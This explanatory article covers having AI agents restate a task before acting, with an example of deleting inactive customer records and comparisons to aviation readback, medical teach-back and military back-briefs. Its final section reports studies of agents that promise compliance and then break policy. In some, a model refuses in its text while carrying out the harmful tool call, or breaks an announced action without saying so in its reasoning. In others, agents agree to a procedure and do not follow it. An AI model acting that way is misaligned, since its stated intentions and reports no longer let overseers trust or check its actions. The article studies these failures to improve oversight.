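# Checking That an AI Agent Has Understood a Task by Having It Restate the Task First

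## What restating a task before acting is, step by step

Restating a task before acting is a way to check whether an AI agent has understood an instruction. Before starting work, the agent states what it thinks a person has asked it to do, and it goes ahead only if the person agrees. People use the same check with one another. Pilots read clearances back to air traffic controllers, and nurses ask patients to explain instructions in their own words. The check was also used with computers long before today's language models. In the 1970s, Edgar Codd's Rendezvous, a system for querying databases in ordinary English, ran each query only after the user accepted the system's interpretation of it.

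An agent here is an AI model that takes actions through software tools, such as editing files or sending messages, as well as writing text. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) describes an agent's work as a loop: the model plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts, and repeats until it finishes or needs something from a person. Because the loop can run without supervision, an agent that misunderstands a task may spend an hour changing things before anyone looks, whereas a reader can discard a chatbot's bad answer. *When Should Users Check?* (2025), a study of confirmation in multi-step tasks, found that agents typically ran from start to finish on their own and that users inspected only the final result.

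### An instruction with two readings

Suppose an online shop is moving its customer database to a new system, and a manager tells an agent, "Delete the records of inactive customers before Friday's migration." "Inactive" could mean that a customer has not logged in for a year, or that the customer has not bought anything for a year. Each of these is a reading, meaning an interpretation that settles what would count as carrying out the instruction. Under the login reading, the agent would delete a customer whose coffee order renews automatically but who has not logged in since signing up two years ago, and it would keep a customer who logs in every week to look at prices but last ordered fourteen months ago. Under the purchase reading, it would do the reverse.

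Real retailers don't agree on this either. *ChurnNet* (2026), a paper on predicting which customers a shop will lose, lists cut-offs of 3, 6 and 12 months without a purchase, and rules that compare the time since a customer's last order with their usual gap between orders.

Some customers also have open disputes with the shop, over a refund for instance, and the shop must keep their records however "inactive" is defined. This is a tacit requirement, something the person expects of the work but has not said. The manager would probably mention it at once if disputes came up, but so far they haven't.

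### The steps and what they assume

The sequence starts with the person's instruction, on the assumption that it says what they want, or enough for the agent to work out the rest. Instructions often leave out constraints, which are limits on how the agent may do the work. *AM-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on underspecified tasks, found that unclear constraints weakened compliance and that agents seldom asked about them. It recommends that users state which operations the agent may perform, which changes need approval, and whether they want a diagnosis, a proposed change or an applied one. The manager has asked for an applied change and set no limits on it.

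The agent then forms a reading of the request, and it may not notice that other readings were possible. *AgentAbstain* (2026), which tests whether agents know when to hold back, uses the request "clean up my Gmail", where the user could want the agent to archive, delete or unsubscribe. An agent that picks one of these without acknowledging the others fails the test. Sometimes the context would settle the meaning. The shop's database might have a column that flags inactive accounts, or a retention policy might define "inactive". But agents often overlook such context and act on the wrong interpretation, according to *ACCORD* (2026), which proposes a method for making them consult it. The agent also may not form a definite reading at this step. A model can write a fluent account of the task and leave "inactive" unsettled until it writes the database query.

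Next, before acting, the agent restates the task by giving its own account of what the person wants done. The check works only if the agent produces this account and the account describes the reading it will actually use. *The Memory Trap* (2026), a study of agents that keep notes between sessions, gives an example in which a user told an agent to remove a step in a storage system that kept failing. The agent first asked the user to confirm, and pointed out that removing the step might make the storage policy less restrictive. The study also describes a user who dismissed a confirmation about one small file, after which the saved notes recorded that this user "prefers action over confirmation", even for irreversible actions. One impatient reply about a trivial chore could therefore lead the agent to skip the restatement when it matters.

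The person now confirms the restatement by comparing it with what they meant and deciding whether to accept, correct or reject it. They have to compare it with their intention because a restatement can match the wording of the instruction and still miss the point. This can be difficult. Users of early database systems like Rendezvous had trouble comparing restatements even with their own original queries. The person also may not have an intention precise enough to compare. If the manager has never thought about logins versus purchases, a good restatement forces a decision that nobody had made, which is useful but different from catching an error.

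Answering a question is also different from giving permission. *Authorization Closure Graph* (2026), a design for customer-service agents, treats a customer's reason for a cancellation as information, and the system still displays the exact action and waits for approval. Similarly, a manager who replies "logins" when the agent asks what "inactive" means has not yet approved a deletion.

Last, the agent acts on the agreed reading, on the assumption that its actions match what the person approved. In *Authorization Closure Graph*, a confirmation covers one action, once, and the person has to approve again if the action or its consequences change. The shop example shows why a designer would want this rule. Suppose the manager approves the login reading on Wednesday. If the agent finds on Thursday that login dates are missing for the oldest accounts and uses purchases for those instead, it is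 no longer doing what the manager approved.

### Enough evidence for the purpose

The theory behind the check comes from research on human conversation. Clark and Schaefer (1989) argue in *Contributing to Discourse* that when Ann says "She's leaving" to Bob, she has not yet succeeded in telling him anything. He may not have heard her, or he may have heard "She's sleeping". He may think that Ann means Diane when she means Connie, or that Connie is leaving her husband when she is leaving her job. So a contribution to a conversation has two phases. In the presentation phase, Ann offers an utterance, and in the acceptance phase, Bob gives evidence that he believes he understands it. They can move on once both believe that he has understood her well enough "for current purposes". Grounding is the joint work of reaching that point, and it adds to their common ground, the things that both take as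 shared.

The phrase about current purposes matters most for the agent. *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) points out that understanding can never be perfect, so people settle for as much as they need for what they are trying to do. They also look for positive evidence of understanding and don't assume it just because nobody has complained. The technique varies with the content. Callers to British directory enquiries repeated the telephone number word for word more than 70% of the time, which makes sense, because one wrong digit makes the number useless. When people need to identify someone, they offer a second description instead. For example, one speaker mentions a young gentleman from the park, and the other asks whether that is Joe Wright. "Inactive customers" is like the second case because it picks out a group of people, and describing the group in a new way tests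 understanding far better than repeating the phrase does.

Clark and Brennan can also explain why the manager's instruction was so loose. People try to minimise their combined effort, and saying something rough and letting the partner help often takes less effort than composing a perfect sentence. This works between colleagues because the listener asks questions. It works less well when the two sides have different standards for understanding. Clark and Brennan imagine a father who teaches a five-year-old boy a game and keeps testing his understanding long after the boy is satisfied. A manager whose agent is about to delete customer records should test the agent's understanding at least as persistently.

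Clark and Schaefer sort the evidence that a listener can give into five kinds, roughly from weakest to strongest:

1. The listener keeps paying attention.
2. The listener starts on the relevant next turn, such as the answer to a question.
3. The listener gives an acknowledgement, such as a nod or "uh huh".
4. The listener demonstrates what they have understood, for example with a paraphrase.
5. The listener repeats all or part of the utterance word for word.

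The top of this ranking is doubtful. Traum objects in *On Clark and Schaefer’s Contribution Model and its applicability to Human-Computer Collaboration* that there is no great evidence for the order, and that a demonstration usually shows more than a verbatim repeat because it shows some understanding as well as perception. For the deletion task Traum is surely right, and Clark and Schaefer's own account of listening explains why. In their account, a listener may miss the utterance entirely, notice only that somebody spoke, hear the words correctly, or understand what the speaker meant. A verbatim repeat shows that the listener heard the words correctly. An agent almost always receives the words of a typed instruction correctly, so the risk lies in how it interprets them.

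Clark and Schaefer note that when someone asks for the horseradish, the other person can say "okay" or simply pass it, and that passing it is itself evidence of understanding. If the other person passes the mustard instead, both people see the mistake and nothing is lost. When an agent deletes records, the deletion also shows how it understood the instruction, but by then the records are gone. The manager therefore needs evidence of the agent's understanding before it acts, and a restatement provides it.

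Clark and Schaefer's model also shows a weakness in restating. Each acceptance must itself be accepted, usually with weaker evidence than before, which is how conversations can end. If the agent restates the task and the manager replies "yes", that reply is no better evidence that the manager read the restatement than "understood" from the agent would have been that it understood the task.

It is debatable whether any of this carries over from people to AI models. In *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) warn that models can perform the outward acts of grounding, such as repeating a partner's words, without any shared plan or goal. They instead judge common ground by whether the person and the model manage to coordinate their actions on a joint puzzle. In *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication*, Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues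 (2024) keep the term "common ground" for agents but use it only to mean practical alignment, without suggesting that agents understand as people do. That is enough for this check, because the manager needs the right records to be preserved and doesn't need to settle what goes on inside the model.

### Five replies to the same instruction

The agent could respond to the manager in several ways before touching the real database.

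| Reply | What the agent writes or does | What the manager learns |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgement | "Understood, I'll take care of it." | The instruction arrived, and the agent treats it as a request |
| Verbatim repeat | "Delete the records of inactive customers before Friday's migration." | The wording arrived intact |
| Paraphrase | "Remove every customer who has not logged in for twelve months, by Thursday night." | The agent describes the login reading |
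| Plan | "Select customers with no login for 365 days, back up the table, delete their profiles, orders and support tickets, then compare the counts." | The login reading, the backup, and how much disappears along with each customer |
| Trial run | The agent carries out the deletion on a copy and lists the customers who vanished | What the agent's method does to actual records |

The acknowledgement and the verbatim repeat would be the same whichever way the agent read "inactive", so the manager can't use either to find out which reading it adopted. A paraphrase can reveal the reading if it spells out what "inactive" means. "Clear out dormant accounts ahead of the move" doesn't, because it only replaces one vague word with another.

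A plan also states how the agent will do the task. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has a Plan Mode in which the agent shows what it intends to do, and the user can review, edit and approve all of it before the agent carries it out. In the shop example, the plan is the first reply with a decent chance of bringing up the disputes, but only by accident, because the manager may see "support tickets" in the list of things to delete and think of the refunds.

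A trial run, which means carrying out the task on a small sample or a copy, lets the manager see what the agent does instead of reading a description of it. It could reveal the dispute problem directly if the data includes a customer with an open dispute and the manager recognises the name, but a sample of fifty customers may not include one. The manager would also have to guess the rule behind the list of names, whereas the paraphrase gives the rule explicitly. It seems sensible to use both a trial run and a paraphrase before a deletion that nobody can undo.

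### Grasping, being able and doing

A manager who asks whether an agent understood a task may want to know whether it grasped the words, whether it can do the work, or whether it will do the work as agreed. Pilots have separate words for some of these. In *Common Pilot ATC Radio Phrases*, a handout from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, "wilco" means that the pilot has heard the message and will comply, and "unable" means that the pilot cannot comply. Bansal and colleagues make a similar distinction for agents, treating what the agent should achieve, what it can do and what it is about to do as separate communication problems.

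A restatement mainly shows whether an agent understands a task. The agent may still be unable to do it, as in an example from Bansal and colleagues. They asked ChatGPT to chart features from a public dataset about leaves, and it used simulated data because it could not reach the internet from the command line where its code was running. It could probably have restated the request flawlessly. This gap arises partly because an agent's ability depends on more than its model. Anthropic counts four components in an agent: the model, the instructions and guardrails around it, its tools, and the environment it runs in. If the shop's agent has no access to the order history, it cannot apply the purchase reading, however well it can explain it. The manager would do better to ask which tables the agent can open than to ask for a restatement.

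Bansal and colleagues expect that an agent with an excellent grasp of the user's goal, preferences and constraints will still make mistakes in practice, for example by planning badly or picking the wrong tool. An agent may also state an instruction correctly and then act against it, which is called a say-do gap. A trial run gives some evidence of how the agent will act because it includes actual behaviour, and a restatement written before the work starts gives much less.

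People easily mistake one of these for another. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, had 180 people use an AI assistant for everyday decisions such as buying a smart lock. For half of them, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences. Some of its answers then respected those preferences but broke a requirement stated in the brief, for instance by proposing installation in two weeks when the deadline was one. The people who had answered questions felt better understood and accepted 52% of the faulty answers unchanged, compared with 39% in the other group.

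## Readback, teach-back and back-briefs between people

The people in Zheng and colleagues' experiment felt better understood and accepted more faulty answers. In aviation, medicine and the army, the same mistake can kill someone, so each has a procedure that makes the receiver of an instruction show how they understood it. A pilot repeats the instruction, a patient explains it, and an army officer may have to explain it, present a plan for it and then practise the plan.

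### Readback in aviation

An air traffic controller radios an instruction to a pilot, such as a new altitude, and the pilot reads it back. The controller compares the readback with the original and corrects any difference that matters. In an example from AVweb's *Misheard Mistakes*, the controller says 4,000 feet, the pilot replies "3000", and the controller misses the mistake. The pilot then descends into another aircraft at 3,000 feet. The pilot's slip is a readback error, and the controller's failure to correct it is a hearback error. Under the rules, the controller is responsible for the missed readback.

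Chen, Kopald and colleagues (2017) point out in *Read Back Error Detection using Automatic Speech Recognition* that a pilot who gives a wrong readback may have misheard and be about to follow the wrong instruction, or may have heard correctly and merely misspoken. The controller has to correct the error either way.

Several research teams have counted readback errors in recordings. In *Analysis of Controller-Pilot Voice Communications*, Lennertz, Cardosi and colleagues (2017) examined ten hours of radio traffic from the Kansas City control centre, which contained 1,169 clearances and instructions. Pilots read back eight radio frequencies and one altitude incorrectly.

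| Recordings | Instructions read back wrongly | Errors the controller left uncorrected |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic between airports, 1993, cited by Lennertz and colleagues | 0.76% | 11% |
| Traffic between airports, 2016, counted by Lennertz and colleagues | 0.77% | 22% (two of nine) |
| Control towers, 1990s, summarised by Chen and colleagues | 1% or less | 40% |
| Traffic near airports, a later study summarised by Chen and colleagues | 6% | 92% |

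The difference that makes the last row look alarming may come from the method of counting. Pilots constantly change or drop words in a readback, and somebody has to decide which changes are errors. Chen and colleagues examined 150 exchanges at Kennedy airport in New York. In one, a controller told a pilot to turn right onto a taxiway and stop before the next one, and the pilot's reply left out the turn. The controller let this pass, possibly because turning right was the obvious way to go. A strict count would record an error that the controller missed, when the controller may have judged that the omission didn't matter.

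*The Outcome of ATC Message Length and Complexity* (Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix, 2009) shows how much the count depends on this choice. In 51 hours of recordings from five US centres, about 71% of pilots' responses were faulty in some way. Nearly all the faults were omissions, and only 4% of responses contained a wrong or transposed item. Wrong items were more common when a controller's message covered two or more topics, such as an altitude and a radio frequency. Prinzo and colleagues recommend at most three topics per message. They also warn that a reply of only a call sign, or a call sign and "roger", can leave the controller unsure whether the pilot understood.

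Uncorrected readback errors rarely lead to anything serious. Chen and colleagues estimate that US towers had one runway incursion (an aircraft on a runway without authorisation) for every 163,000 readback errors that controllers failed to correct. Many of those errors were presumably trivial, or slips of the tongue by pilots who then did the right thing. Controllers also keep watching the aircraft after the readback, so they have another chance to notice a problem.

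### The exchange at Tenerife

The deadliest accident in aviation history followed a readback that nobody corrected. On 27 March 1977, in fog, a KLM Boeing 747 stood at the end of the runway at Los Rodeos airport on Tenerife while a Pan Am 747 was still taxiing along the same runway. The controller gave the KLM crew a route clearance, which covers where to fly after departure but isn't permission to take off. The clearance contained the word "take-off" because it included which way to turn afterwards.

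The KLM first officer read the route back and added that they were "now at take-off". The captain had already started the take-off run. The controller took the phrase to mean that the aircraft was in position and waiting, answered "OK", and then told the crew to stand by. This overlapped with the Pan Am crew's message that they were still on the runway, so the KLM crew heard the "OK" followed by a squeal. The two aircraft collided and 583 people died.

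The readback confirmed the route correctly. The fatal misunderstanding was about whether the crew had permission to take off, and the only words about that could be understood in two ways. Each side understood them the way it expected to. The controller's "OK" then made things worse, because it sounded like agreement but didn't show which meaning the controller had accepted. If the controller had replied "You are holding in position", the crew could have contradicted it. The shop's agent would make a similar mistake if it took the manager's answer "logins" as permission to delete.

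After the accident, aviation authorities restricted the word "take-off" to the permission itself and its cancellation, and controllers now say "departure" in other contexts. Simple repetition works as well as it does in aviation partly because the profession has already removed much of the ambiguity from its vocabulary. A pilot who hears the words correctly usually knows what they mean, whereas a phrase like "inactive customers" has no standard meaning that an agent could rely on in the same way.

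### Teach-back in medicine

In *Expert recommendations on sharing medical information with patients*, an interview study, a doctor remembers a man with diabetes who was taking glipizide. The doctor asked him to add a second drug, metformin, twice a day. Three months later, the patient's blood sugar was still high. He had been taking the metformin but had stopped the glipizide because he thought the doctor wanted him to switch.

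The patient had heard the new drug's name correctly, so a readback of "metformin, twice a day" would have raised no suspicion. If the doctor had asked which pills he was going to take the next morning, his answer would probably have revealed the problem. Teach-back is meant to catch this kind of error. The patient explains the instructions in their own words, and the clinician corrects any misunderstanding and checks again until the patient gets it right.

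Clinicians need a procedure for checking understanding because patients often don't reveal their confusion. *Does that make sense?* (Coleman, 2026), a lecture to a bioethics conference, lists the reasons. Patients remember about half of what they hear in a clinic. They overestimate how much they understand, and some hide their confusion out of shame. If a doctor asks "Does that make sense?", they are likely to say yes even when it doesn't. Good verbal skills can also hide a lack of understanding, which matters for AI models because they are fluent about almost everything.

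*Utilizing the "teach-back" method to improve surgical informed consent and shared decision-making* (Seely, Higgs and Nigh, 2022) recommends that the clinician reduce the patient's embarrassment by beginning with a sentence such as "I want to make sure I explained correctly." This presents the exercise as a test of the explanation rather than of the patient, which is also more accurate, since a failed teach-back often means that the instruction was unclear.

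The best-known test of teach-back in emergency care is EM-TeBa, a Dutch study in one hospital, reported in *The impact of teach-back on patient recall and understanding of discharge information* (Mahajan, Hogewoning and colleagues, 2020). The researchers first followed 239 patients who went home after the usual talk with a doctor. They then trained the nurses and followed 244 patients who also did a teach-back with a nurse after the doctor had left. A researcher asked all the patients about their diagnosis, treatment, follow-up appointments and which symptoms meant they should return to a doctor.

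After the usual talk, 49.0% of patients had a gap in at least one of these areas, compared with 11.9% after teach-back. In phone calls two to four days later, the figures were 53.1% and 34.1%. Teach-back added an average of 1 minute 39 seconds to a talk of just over three minutes.

The telephone figures are a better measure of what patients remembered after going home. In the hospital, the researcher asked about the same four areas as the nurse had just before, so the teach-back patients had already practised for the test. About half of their advantage disappeared within days. The study was also neither randomised nor blinded, and more of the control patients went home during the busiest hours, although a statistical adjustment showed no significant effect of timing.

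EM-TeBa also shows that teach-back doesn't reveal what the doctor left out. In more than a third of the conversations, the doctor never mentioned the symptoms that should bring the patient back. The researchers didn't ask patients about areas that the doctor had left out, so these omissions don't appear among the gaps. A patient can perfectly explain everything the doctor said and still not know when to return. Similarly, the shop's agent can't restate a rule about open disputes that the manager never gave it.

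### How strong the medical evidence is

Talevski, Wong Shee and colleagues (2020), in *Teach-back*, reviewed 20 studies and judged teach-back effective in 19 of them. They rated seven of the studies as weak and only four as strong. The outcomes ranged from happiness after breast cancer to foot care in diabetes. With so many successes on such different measures, often in small studies, it is reasonable to suspect that some disappointing results were never published.

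Later reviews are more cautious, and they disagree about whether teach-back improves knowledge, the outcome one would expect it to improve first. *Use of the Teach-Back Method in Adults with Cardiovascular Disease* (Rosa, Nardin and colleagues, 2026) covered 18 studies, only five of them randomised trials. It found that knowledge and self-care improved most consistently, while results for hospital readmissions were mixed. A 2026 meta-analysis by Vick and colleagues covered only randomised trials and found no consistent effect on knowledge, according to *Teach-Back-Based Interventions for Parents and Caregivers in Pediatric Healthcare* (Şenol, Ozcelik and Avcı, 2026). The meta-analysis did report that patients felt more able to manage their health and kept better to certain health behaviours, but the certainty of this evidence was low to very low.

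Şenol and colleagues reviewed nine randomised trials with 1,299 participants and found the clearest benefit in how accurately parents dose their children's medicine. In one trial, 5.4% of parents in the teach-back group got the dose of a daily medicine wrong by more than a fifth, compared with 47.8% of the others. But the teach-back group also received picture-based instructions and a standard measuring tool, so it is unclear how much teach-back contributed. Another trial came closer to isolating its effect by giving 85 caregivers a visual guide to the right amount of toothpaste for a child and adding teach-back for about half of them. Teach-back made no significant difference.

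These trials mostly measure whether patients know more or behave better afterwards, which depends on memory and motivation as well as on the conversation. A manager checking an agent would rather know how often the check exposes a misreading that would otherwise have gone unnoticed, and the trials rarely report that. Teach-back could be excellent at exposing misreadings and still have a weak effect on what patients remember a month later.

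Clinicians also use teach-back much less than they believe. Seely and colleagues describe a study in which trainee doctors thought they used it 60% of the time but actually used it 2.5% of the time. After training, the actual rate rose to 53%. One of the experts in the interview study said that asking patients to repeat what they just heard can sound condescending. With an AI agent, nobody has to remember to ask, because a designer can make the agent restate every irreversible task.

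### When the patient demonstrates

To check a practical skill, the clinician can ask the patient to demonstrate it, which is known as show-back. Coleman suggests saying, "Show me how you use this inhaler." In one small study that Talevski and colleagues include, 86% of 42 hospital patients used an inhaler correctly after one round of instruction and checking, and all of them did after a second round.

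The dosing trials show why an explanation may not be enough. Şenol and colleagues describe one in which parents went home with a new liquid medicine after both teach-back and show-back. About two days later, 93.4% of them could report the correct dose, but 30.4% made some error when measuring it. Most of these errors must have been small, since the average error was only 1% of the dose, but quite a few parents evidently knew the right dose and still measured a slightly different amount. People who can explain a task correctly can usually do it, but some make mistakes even on a task as simple as filling a syringe.

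### Confirmation brief, back-brief and rehearsal

People who receive an army order often have to work out for themselves how to carry it out, a difficulty that pilots mostly don't face with radio instructions. US Army doctrine has three checks for this, each at a different time.

The confirmation brief comes immediately after the order. Subordinate leaders tell the commander what they understand the order to be, including their own tasks and how these fit with what other units are doing. They also state the commander's intent, which covers the purpose of the operation and the result to aim for even if the plan fails. The brief thus covers more than a readback. Suppose the order is to take a bridge. An officer could repeat this accurately without knowing whether the commander wants to use the bridge or to keep the enemy from using it. If the purpose is to keep the enemy from using it, the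 officer might blow it up.

Subordinates give the back-brief later, when they have had time to plan, and explain how they intend to carry out the mission. Some misunderstandings only appear at this stage. For example, an officer may describe the commander's intent accurately but then plan to move along a road that the commander wanted to keep free for supplies.

In a rehearsal, leaders or whole units practise the actions they expect to perform. They may talk through them over a map, walk through them on a model of the terrain or carry them out in full on similar ground. A rehearsal can reveal problems that don't appear in any single unit's plan, such as two companies reaching the same crossroads at the same time. A full rehearsal takes the most time, so leaders often have to settle for a smaller one.

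The doctrine describes these steps but doesn't measure how many errors each one catches, so it is better as a source of ideas than as evidence. The most useful idea for agents is the timing. If the shop's agent restates its task as soon as it receives the instruction, it can give its definition of "inactive" and say what it thinks the deletion is for. If the purpose is only to keep unused accounts out of the new system, the manager may realise that the agent could archive them instead. But the agent hasn't looked at the database yet, so it can't know that login dates are missing for the oldest accounts. If it first inspects the tables without changing anything, and then explains how it would select the records, the manager learns about the missing dates before approving the deletion. For a sizeable task, it seems worth asking for both restatements.

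### What carries over to an AI agent

Readback is mainly a check against mishearing, which is rarely a problem when a person types the instruction. In aviation, controllers can now send some instructions to the cockpit as text. Lennertz and colleagues note that these messages prevent readback and hearback errors, but that a controller can still send a clearance by mistake and a pilot can still misread one. Likewise, a manager can type the wrong instruction to an agent, and the agent can misread a correct one.

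The problem of forgetting applies only partly to agents. A patient may forget half of the instructions on the way home, but an agent that restates a task straight away still has the manager's exact words in its context window, the limited amount of text it can take into account at one time. The agent can lose those words later in a long session, which calls for a different remedy from explaining the task again at the start.

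The findings about the person checking apply almost unchanged, because the checker is still human. Controllers miss errors in readbacks, and clinicians believe they have checked when they haven't. The advice to keep messages short probably applies more to the manager than to the agent. A model can easily repeat a twelve-part instruction, but the manager then has to compare all twelve parts with what they meant. A controller who misses an error can still see the aircraft start to descend and call the pilot back, but an agent may delete records in seconds, which leaves the manager less chance to step in.

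The most doubtful assumption to carry over from people to AI agents is that one who explains a task correctly will also do it correctly. When a patient explains correctly how to use an inhaler, the nurse can also rely on things the patient hasn't said. The patient has probably handled similar objects, wants to breathe more easily and will notice if no medicine comes out. A commander can rely in the same way on an officer's training. These things link what people say to what they do, though the dosing trial shows that the link is imperfect. We can't assume that a model has the same link, and there is evidence that what models explain and what they do can differ in ways that would be strange in a person. A good restatement from an agent is therefore weaker evidence that it will do the task correctly than one from a nurse or a pilot.

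The friendly opening that Seely and colleagues recommend is unlikely to make an AI agent more candid, because embarrassment is a poor explanation for anything a model writes. Agents can still behave like embarrassed patients for other reasons. *AM-Bench* found that agents seldom ask about unclear constraints, and an agent can write "understood" without having settled on an interpretation. Clinicians ask patients for an explanation instead of accepting a yes, and that part of teach-back doesn't depend on why the yes was unreliable.

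## What an agent's "I understand" tells you

Suppose the manager asks the shop's agent whether it has understood the deletion task, and the agent replies "Yes". How useful this reply is depends on what the agent would have written if it had misunderstood. If it would still have written "Yes", the manager has learned nothing from the reply. The manager can use probability theory to work out how much more useful a restatement or a test would be.

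### How much a reply should change the estimate

The likelihood ratio of a reply compares how probable it is from an agent that has understood with how probable it is from one that hasn't:

likelihood ratio = P(reply | understood) ÷ P(reply | misunderstood)

Suppose an agent understands 80 of every 100 tasks its manager gives it (the figures are invented). Before the agent replies, the manager should put the chance that it has understood a task at 80%, which statisticians call the prior. If the agent answers "Yes" every time, the manager gets 80 yeses on tasks the agent understood and 20 on tasks it didn't. A yes is equally likely whether or not the agent understood, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the estimate stays at 80%.

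A restatement is slightly better evidence. Suppose the agent correctly restates 95% of the tasks it has understood and 60% of those it hasn't. The second figure is high because "clear out the dormant accounts" sounds correct under either reading of "inactive", and because an agent can explain a task correctly and then apply the explanation wrongly. The manager sees 76 correct restatements from the 80 understood tasks and 12 from the other 20, so the agent has understood 76 of these 88 tasks, or about 86%.

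The manager could instead ask whether the agent would delete a customer who hasn't logged in for two years but whose coffee order renews automatically. Suppose the agent has understood 80 of 100 tasks, and passes a test like this on 95% of those and 10% of the others. It then passes 78 tests, and 76 of them, about 97%, are for tasks it has understood.

| Check | Passes if it understood | Passes if it misunderstood | Likelihood ratio | Chance it understood, after a pass | Chance it understood, after a failure |
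|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you understand?" | 100% | 100% | 1 | 80% | No failures occur |
| Restatement | 95% | 60% | 1.6 | 86% | 33% |
| Test | 95% | 10% | 9.5 | 97% | 18% |

The same calculation is quicker with odds. A prior of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, and multiplying these by the ratio gives the new odds, which are 38 to 1 for the test.

The restatement and the test differ only in how often an agent that has misunderstood the task still passes, so the manager should choose a check that such an agent would probably fail. A restatement is also more useful than its 86% suggests. A good one raises the manager's confidence by only six points, to 86%, but a bad one lowers it to 33%, as the last column shows, and in this example bad restatements expose 8 of the 20 misunderstandings.

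The estimate also depends on the prior, the agent's chance of choosing the right reading, which may be closer to 50% with a word as loose as "inactive". A correct restatement would then raise the estimate to only 61%, while the test would raise it to 90%. The manager can't make up the difference by asking for the restatement three times and multiplying the ratios, because an agent that wrote "dormant accounts" the first time will probably be just as vague again.

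### Promises that agents give every time

Some real agents behave as the first row of the table describes. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (Kang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) studied whether an agent behaves the same way after a company replaces the model behind it. The study used three open-weight models, which anyone can download, and 96 multiple-choice items from 12 regulated fields, in which the agent could follow a policy or break it. Each run began by asking the agent how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure. The agent then saw the scenario, chose an option and received a message challenging its choice. Another model scored the opening promise from 1 to 5 and judged whether the final choice followed the policy.

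In all 5,760 runs, the promise scored at least 4, meaning a strong commitment. In the standard setup, Gemma still broke the policy in 2.9% of runs, DeepSeek in 5.5% and GLM in 6.2%. A manager who trusted the promise would usually have been right, but no more often than one who assumed compliance without asking, because the agents made the same promise whether they went on to follow the policy or break it.

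Gemma's standard setup described the agent as someone who treats rules as non-negotiable and included notes about occasions when it had resisted pressure. When the researchers removed both, Gemma broke the policy about three times as often but still promised strong compliance every time.

The promises' average scores did vary slightly, from 4.90 for GLM to 4.94 for DeepSeek and 4.98 for Gemma, and the models ranked in the same order on compliance. With three models this could easily be chance, and nobody reading the replies would notice the difference. Kang and colleagues suggest that asking about the policy in the specific scenario might work better than their general question, but they didn't try it.

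*Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026), a study of agents playing poker, gives some support for asking about specifics. The agents' decisions often didn't follow from their reasoning, but they almost always carried out the decision they had stated. So an agent that writes "I will delete everyone without a login since last December" may be giving better evidence than one that writes "I will follow your instructions". The result may not carry over to the shop's agent, though, because a poker player acts straight after deciding and the shop's agent may take a hundred steps.

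*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) seems to show the opposite. Nine models played six economic games, such as sharing a fishery, and departed from a publicly announced action in 56.6% of scenarios. But the researchers had assigned the announcements, so the models were breaking promises they hadn't made, and doing so often earned a higher payoff. Shi and colleagues expect models to break their own promises too. They may be right, but a model's own announcement comes from the same process that chooses its action, so the two could match better. The more worrying finding for a manager is that most models usually broke the promise without saying so in their reasoning, so reading the reasoning would give little warning.

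An agent can also say it won't do something and then do it. *Lumen-bench* (2026), a safety test of models that use tools, recorded 16,822 cases in which a model made a substantive tool call. In 8.57% of them, the model refused or objected in its text but did the harmful thing anyway through its tool call. Llama-4-Scout did this in about half of its cases, while Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 never did. A manager who reads "I won't delete records with open disputes" should check that those records still exist.

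### Asking how confident the agent is

A manager who asks an agent for its chance of success instead of a yes may still get an overconfident answer. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, collected such estimates for 100 difficult programming tasks. Before any work began, an agent that could read the code but not change or run it estimated the chance that an agent built on the same model would succeed. Gemini 3 Pro's estimates averaged 99%, but it succeeded 22% of the time.

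An overconfident forecast could still be useful if it were higher for the tasks that went well. One way to measure this is to check how often a model's forecast was higher for a task it solved than for one it failed. Guessing would give 50%. Gemini scored 53%, GPT-5.2-Codex 62% and Claude Opus 4.5 64%, though these figures are imprecise because there were only 100 tasks. Asking several models didn't help much either. In 87% of cases, all three agreed on whether a task would succeed, but they were right in only 13% of those.

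When Kaddour and colleagues told agents to look for bugs in their finished work before judging it, the agents gave lower estimates of their success. GPT's estimates fell by 11 points on the successes and 12 on the failures, so they were no better at helping a manager pick out the failures. Gemini's and Claude's estimates fell further on failures, which would help, but the difference was too small to be sure of.

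These forecasts concern success rather than understanding, but they suggest that a confident tone before the work starts is poor evidence of either. Agents are overconfident outside programming too. *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026), a November study of agents acting in physical or simulated surroundings, found that eight models generally expected near-complete success before they began and still overestimated their results afterwards.

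### Fifty files and a batch tool

*The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026) compares how often models agree to follow a procedure with how often their tool logs show that they followed it. The compliance gap is the first rate minus the second. In the paper's opening example, an auditor tells an assistant to open fifty files individually, without scripts. The assistant agrees and then reads them all in one batch.

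In the main experiment, six models received 50 files and a tool that could process them in a batch. Each model had ten sessions with each of four wordings. The table shows the percentage of files the models read individually.

| Wording | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Mistral Small 24B | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare request | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
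| "As a senior auditor" | 31 | 100 | 60 | 100 | 10 | 62 |
| "Deadline tomorrow" | 100 | 100 | 70 | 100 | 30 | 48 |
| Batch reading forbidden | 100 | 100 | 93 | 90 | 10 | 0 |

Shin emphasises the results showing zero compliance. When given only the request, Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to follow the procedure in all ten sessions but never followed it. The six models together agreed at least 90% of the time.

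It isn't clear, though, that the models disobeyed any instruction. Shin gives the bare wording only as "check these files" and doesn't print the full prompts. If that was the whole request, reading the files in a batch was a sensible way to carry it out. But the models could hardly have agreed to a procedure that nobody had mentioned, so the prompt may have included one. In the deadline row, three models went from reading no files individually to reading all of them, even though a deadline should make models more likely to use the batch tool. This is hard to explain unless the prompts differed in other ways.

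The last row is the safest guide for the manager because the request explicitly forbade batch reading. Four of the six models complied 90% to 100% of the time, while GPT-4o and Llama mostly or entirely ignored the ban. In another experiment with the default wording, when somebody noticed the problem, one correction during the session fixed it in all 30 sessions.

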